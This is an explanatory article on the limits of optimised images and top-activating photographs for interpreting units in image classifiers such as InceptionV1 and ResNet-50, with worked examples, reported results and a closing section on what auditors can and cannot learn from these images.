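Even an optimised image that passed the check would show only what the unit responds to most, whereas most photographs excite a unit moderately or not at all. Suppose the activation depends on a single number x between 0 and 1. A researcher knows that it is lowest at x = 0, where it is 0, and highest at x = 1, where it is 1. One function that fits is f(x) = x. Another is

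g(x) = 0.01x, for x up to 0.9
g(x) = 0.009 + 9.91(x − 0.9), for x from 0.9 to 1

At x = 0.8, f gives 0.8 and g gives 0.008. The two functions have the same extremes, so the researcher cannot tell which one describes the unit. A prediction of 0.404, halfway between the two values, is wrong by 0.396 either way, and any other prediction would be further off for one of the functions. In a classifier, x would be a whole image. A unit like f responds fairly strongly to a partly hidden dog, while a unit like g hardly responds unless the dog is almost perfect.

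Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version of this. They assume an ideal search that finds the images with the highest and lowest possible activations and gives both values. Guessing the midpoint of those values for every other image is never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no rule for predicting activations from the search results can guarantee a smaller error.

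The proof uses pairs of functions like f and g. One stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs steadily to 1, while the other climbs to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. Their values at x = 0.5 are 0 and 1, so any single prediction for that point is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A large enough network of ReLU units can compute either function exactly, because both consist of straight pieces.

The researcher might know something more about the function. The table shows what the two extremes then guarantee for every possible input.

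| What the researcher knows about the function | Exact value? | Approximate value? | Whether it is nearer the highest or lowest value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No | No |
| It is a network trained to minimise its average error | No | No | No |
| It cannot change faster than a known limit | No | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No | No |
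| It only rises or only falls | No | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bulges above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No | No |
| It is a straight line with one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Knowing that the function is convex might reduce the unavoidable error from half the range to a quarter, but no further. The only functions with a full guarantee are far simpler than any unit in a classifier.

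### Whether trained networks behave that badly

People predict a unit's response to photographs from optimised images better than chance. This is compatible with the theorem, because a guarantee has to cover the worst case, which training may rarely produce. Researchers also want predictions only for photographs, which are a tiny fraction of all possible images.

Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction. A person's way of interpreting the images may happen to suit a particular unit. But there is always another possible function with the same extremes for which that person would be wrong, and the researchers know of no way to tell the two cases apart in advance. This defends the theorem, but the other function matters in practice only if training produces units like it. The researchers say training could plausibly do so because their counterexamples are simple, but they leave open how often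 it does.

Their argument also applies to top-activating photographs, as they acknowledge, because two simple functions can share their ten highest points and differ greatly near them. More generally, no finite set of measurements determines an arbitrary function's values everywhere else. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer top-activating photographs to optimised images.

A random sample of photographs provides a weaker guarantee, but requires no assumptions about the unit. Suppose a researcher predicts whether a unit will fire on 1,000 random new photographs and is right 950 times. The error rate on further photographs from the same source is then very likely between about 3.6 and 6.4 per cent. This range does not show which photographs the researcher will get wrong, and it does not apply to other kinds of photograph. But for most purposes the error rate is what a researcher needs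 to know, and the extremes alone are not enough to estimate it.

There is also direct evidence that the values in between matter in a trained network. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) ablated each channel of a ResNet-50 in turn and measured how much this changed the network's accuracy and loss on each ImageNet validation photograph. They then ranked the photographs by how strongly each activated the channel. The table shows how much of a channel's total effect came from the top-ranked photographs, averaged over all channels.

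| Photographs included | Share of the channel's total effect (%) |
|---|---|
| Top 0.2 per cent | 1.5 |
| Top 2 per cent | 10.2 |
| Top 10 per cent | 31.4 |
| Top 50 per cent | 77.5 |

A photograph in the top 0.2 per cent had more than seven times the average effect, but there are only 100 such photographs, so together they account for very little of the total. The measure counts helpful and harmful changes alike, and a large share of the total may come from many tiny changes in the loss that don't affect any classification. Even so, understanding only a unit's strongest responses means missing most of what it does.

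A channel's weaker responses may also have a different cause from its strongest ones. Channel 136 in a late layer of the network responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. An explanation based on its maximum would probably leave out the dogs. Huskies often appear in snow, so some of the dog photographs may excite the channel because of the snow, and covering it would test this. Channel 140 is less of a problem because it responds to birds throughout its range, although the kinds of bird change.

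Oikarinen and Weng also tested their labelling method, Linear Explanations, with several concepts per unit. On new photographs, the activations predicted from its descriptions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real ones, about twice that of CLIP-Dissect. But when Oikarinen and Weng replaced the real activations in the network with the predicted ones, the predictions scored only 0.07, on a scale where 1 is perfect and always using the unit's average activation gives 0.

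### What further assumptions would add

A limit on how fast the activation can change would rule out functions like g. Suppose the researcher knows that the slope never exceeds 1.2. The activation is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so at x = 0.8 it must be between 1 − 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 and 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. But if the slope can be as high as 2, the activation at x = 0.5 can again be anything from 0 to 1.

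Adversarial examples show that small changes to an image can sharply change an ordinary classifier's response, so such a limit doesn't help much. Networks trained to resist these examples respond more gradually. This may be why people found the optimised images from one such network, a ResNet-50, more helpful, but a single network is weak evidence.

Linearity helps less than one might expect. Take a unit with two pixels, each between 0 and 1, and the activation

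a·x₁ + (1 − a)·(1 − x₂)

where a is an unknown number between 0 and 1. Whatever a is, the activation is lowest at (0, 1), where it is 0, and highest at (1, 0), where it is 1. At (1, 1) the activation equals a, so it could be 0.01 or 0.99.

The difficulty comes from the limits on the pixel values, which force both extremes into corners of the allowed range. If the search fixes the length of the image instead, as Erhan and colleagues did, two images are enough to recover the unit's weights and bias. The two-pixel unit from the second section had the sum 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 before its ReLU. Among images of length 1, this sum is highest at (0.6, 0.8), where it is 3, and lowest at (−0.6, −0.8), where it is −7. Half the difference between these values is 5, and multiplying (0.6, 0.8) by 5 gives the weights, 3 and 4. The average of the two values is the bias, −2. With the weights and bias, the researcher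 can predict the unit's response to any image. This method works for first-layer filters but not for later units, which are not linear in the pixels.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether units that are closer to linear are easier to understand. They used 84 units of InceptionV1 for which Zimmermann and colleagues had already measured how well people could use the optimised images. For each unit, they ran gradient ascent from its 20 strongest photographs and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps, which would be zero for a linear unit. People had done better on units whose gradient turned less in the first few steps, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and accuracy (p = 0.001). The relationship weakened when the researchers included later steps, and they found no relationship with a second measure of linearity. They call this evidence preliminary, and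 it is probably weaker than the p-value suggests because they examined paths of many different lengths.

Assumptions about the images may be more useful than assumptions about the unit. If ordinary inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average activation is 0.5 for f and about 0.05 for g, so a handful of measurements would distinguish them. The sampling method of Zhou and colleagues uses such an assumption. With a lower target level, it can also show what excites a unit moderately.

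Zhou and colleagues compared this approach with keeping only the images above a threshold, which is roughly how lists of top-activating photographs are made. Many images that pass a threshold only just pass it, so a slightly different threshold can change which images are selected and what the unit seems to respond to. In a two-dimensional toy example, they matched the two approaches for average activation. At the highest level tested, their samples differed from the natural distribution by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.62 for the threshold. Their samples also changed less when the target level moved slightly.

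### Limits for outside audits

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to explore a network, but not to confirm a claim about it. They recommend always combining them with other methods, such as examining photographs from the dataset. They also ask anyone who proposes a new way of making such images to run the layer-by-layer check. In a one-page summary of the work, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues suggest building more structure into networks instead of trying to explain arbitrary ones afterwards.

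In their 2019 survey, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune proposed making activation maximisation part of the testing of AI applications. A regulator might use it to check a company's network for unwanted behaviour, but would need to confirm the results with other evidence. Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimised images mislead while its accuracy barely changes. If a company wanted to hide that its classifier relies on people's gender, harmless-looking optimised images would be no evidence that the classifier ignores gender.

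Adding top-activating photographs does not remove the risk, because other researchers have found ways to manipulate those too. An auditor can look for known kinds of tampering, but a developer can respond with new ones, as has happened with adversarial attacks and defences. Most developers do not intend to tamper, and an auditor may have good reason to trust a particular company. The images could still mislead, because the mismatch in InceptionV1 and the weak responses in ResNet-50 both occurred in networks that nobody had tampered with.

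An auditor can still use a suspicious optimised image as a lead. If the image for a class such as "doctor" shows only men, the auditor can collect photographs that the developer has never seen, edit some to change only the person's apparent gender, and compare the network's outputs. A consistent difference is evidence of a problem whether or not the optimised image was accurate. If there is no difference, the result applies only to photographs like those tested. Changing apparent gender may have no effect on the outputs for studio portraits but still affect them for photographs from a hospital ward.
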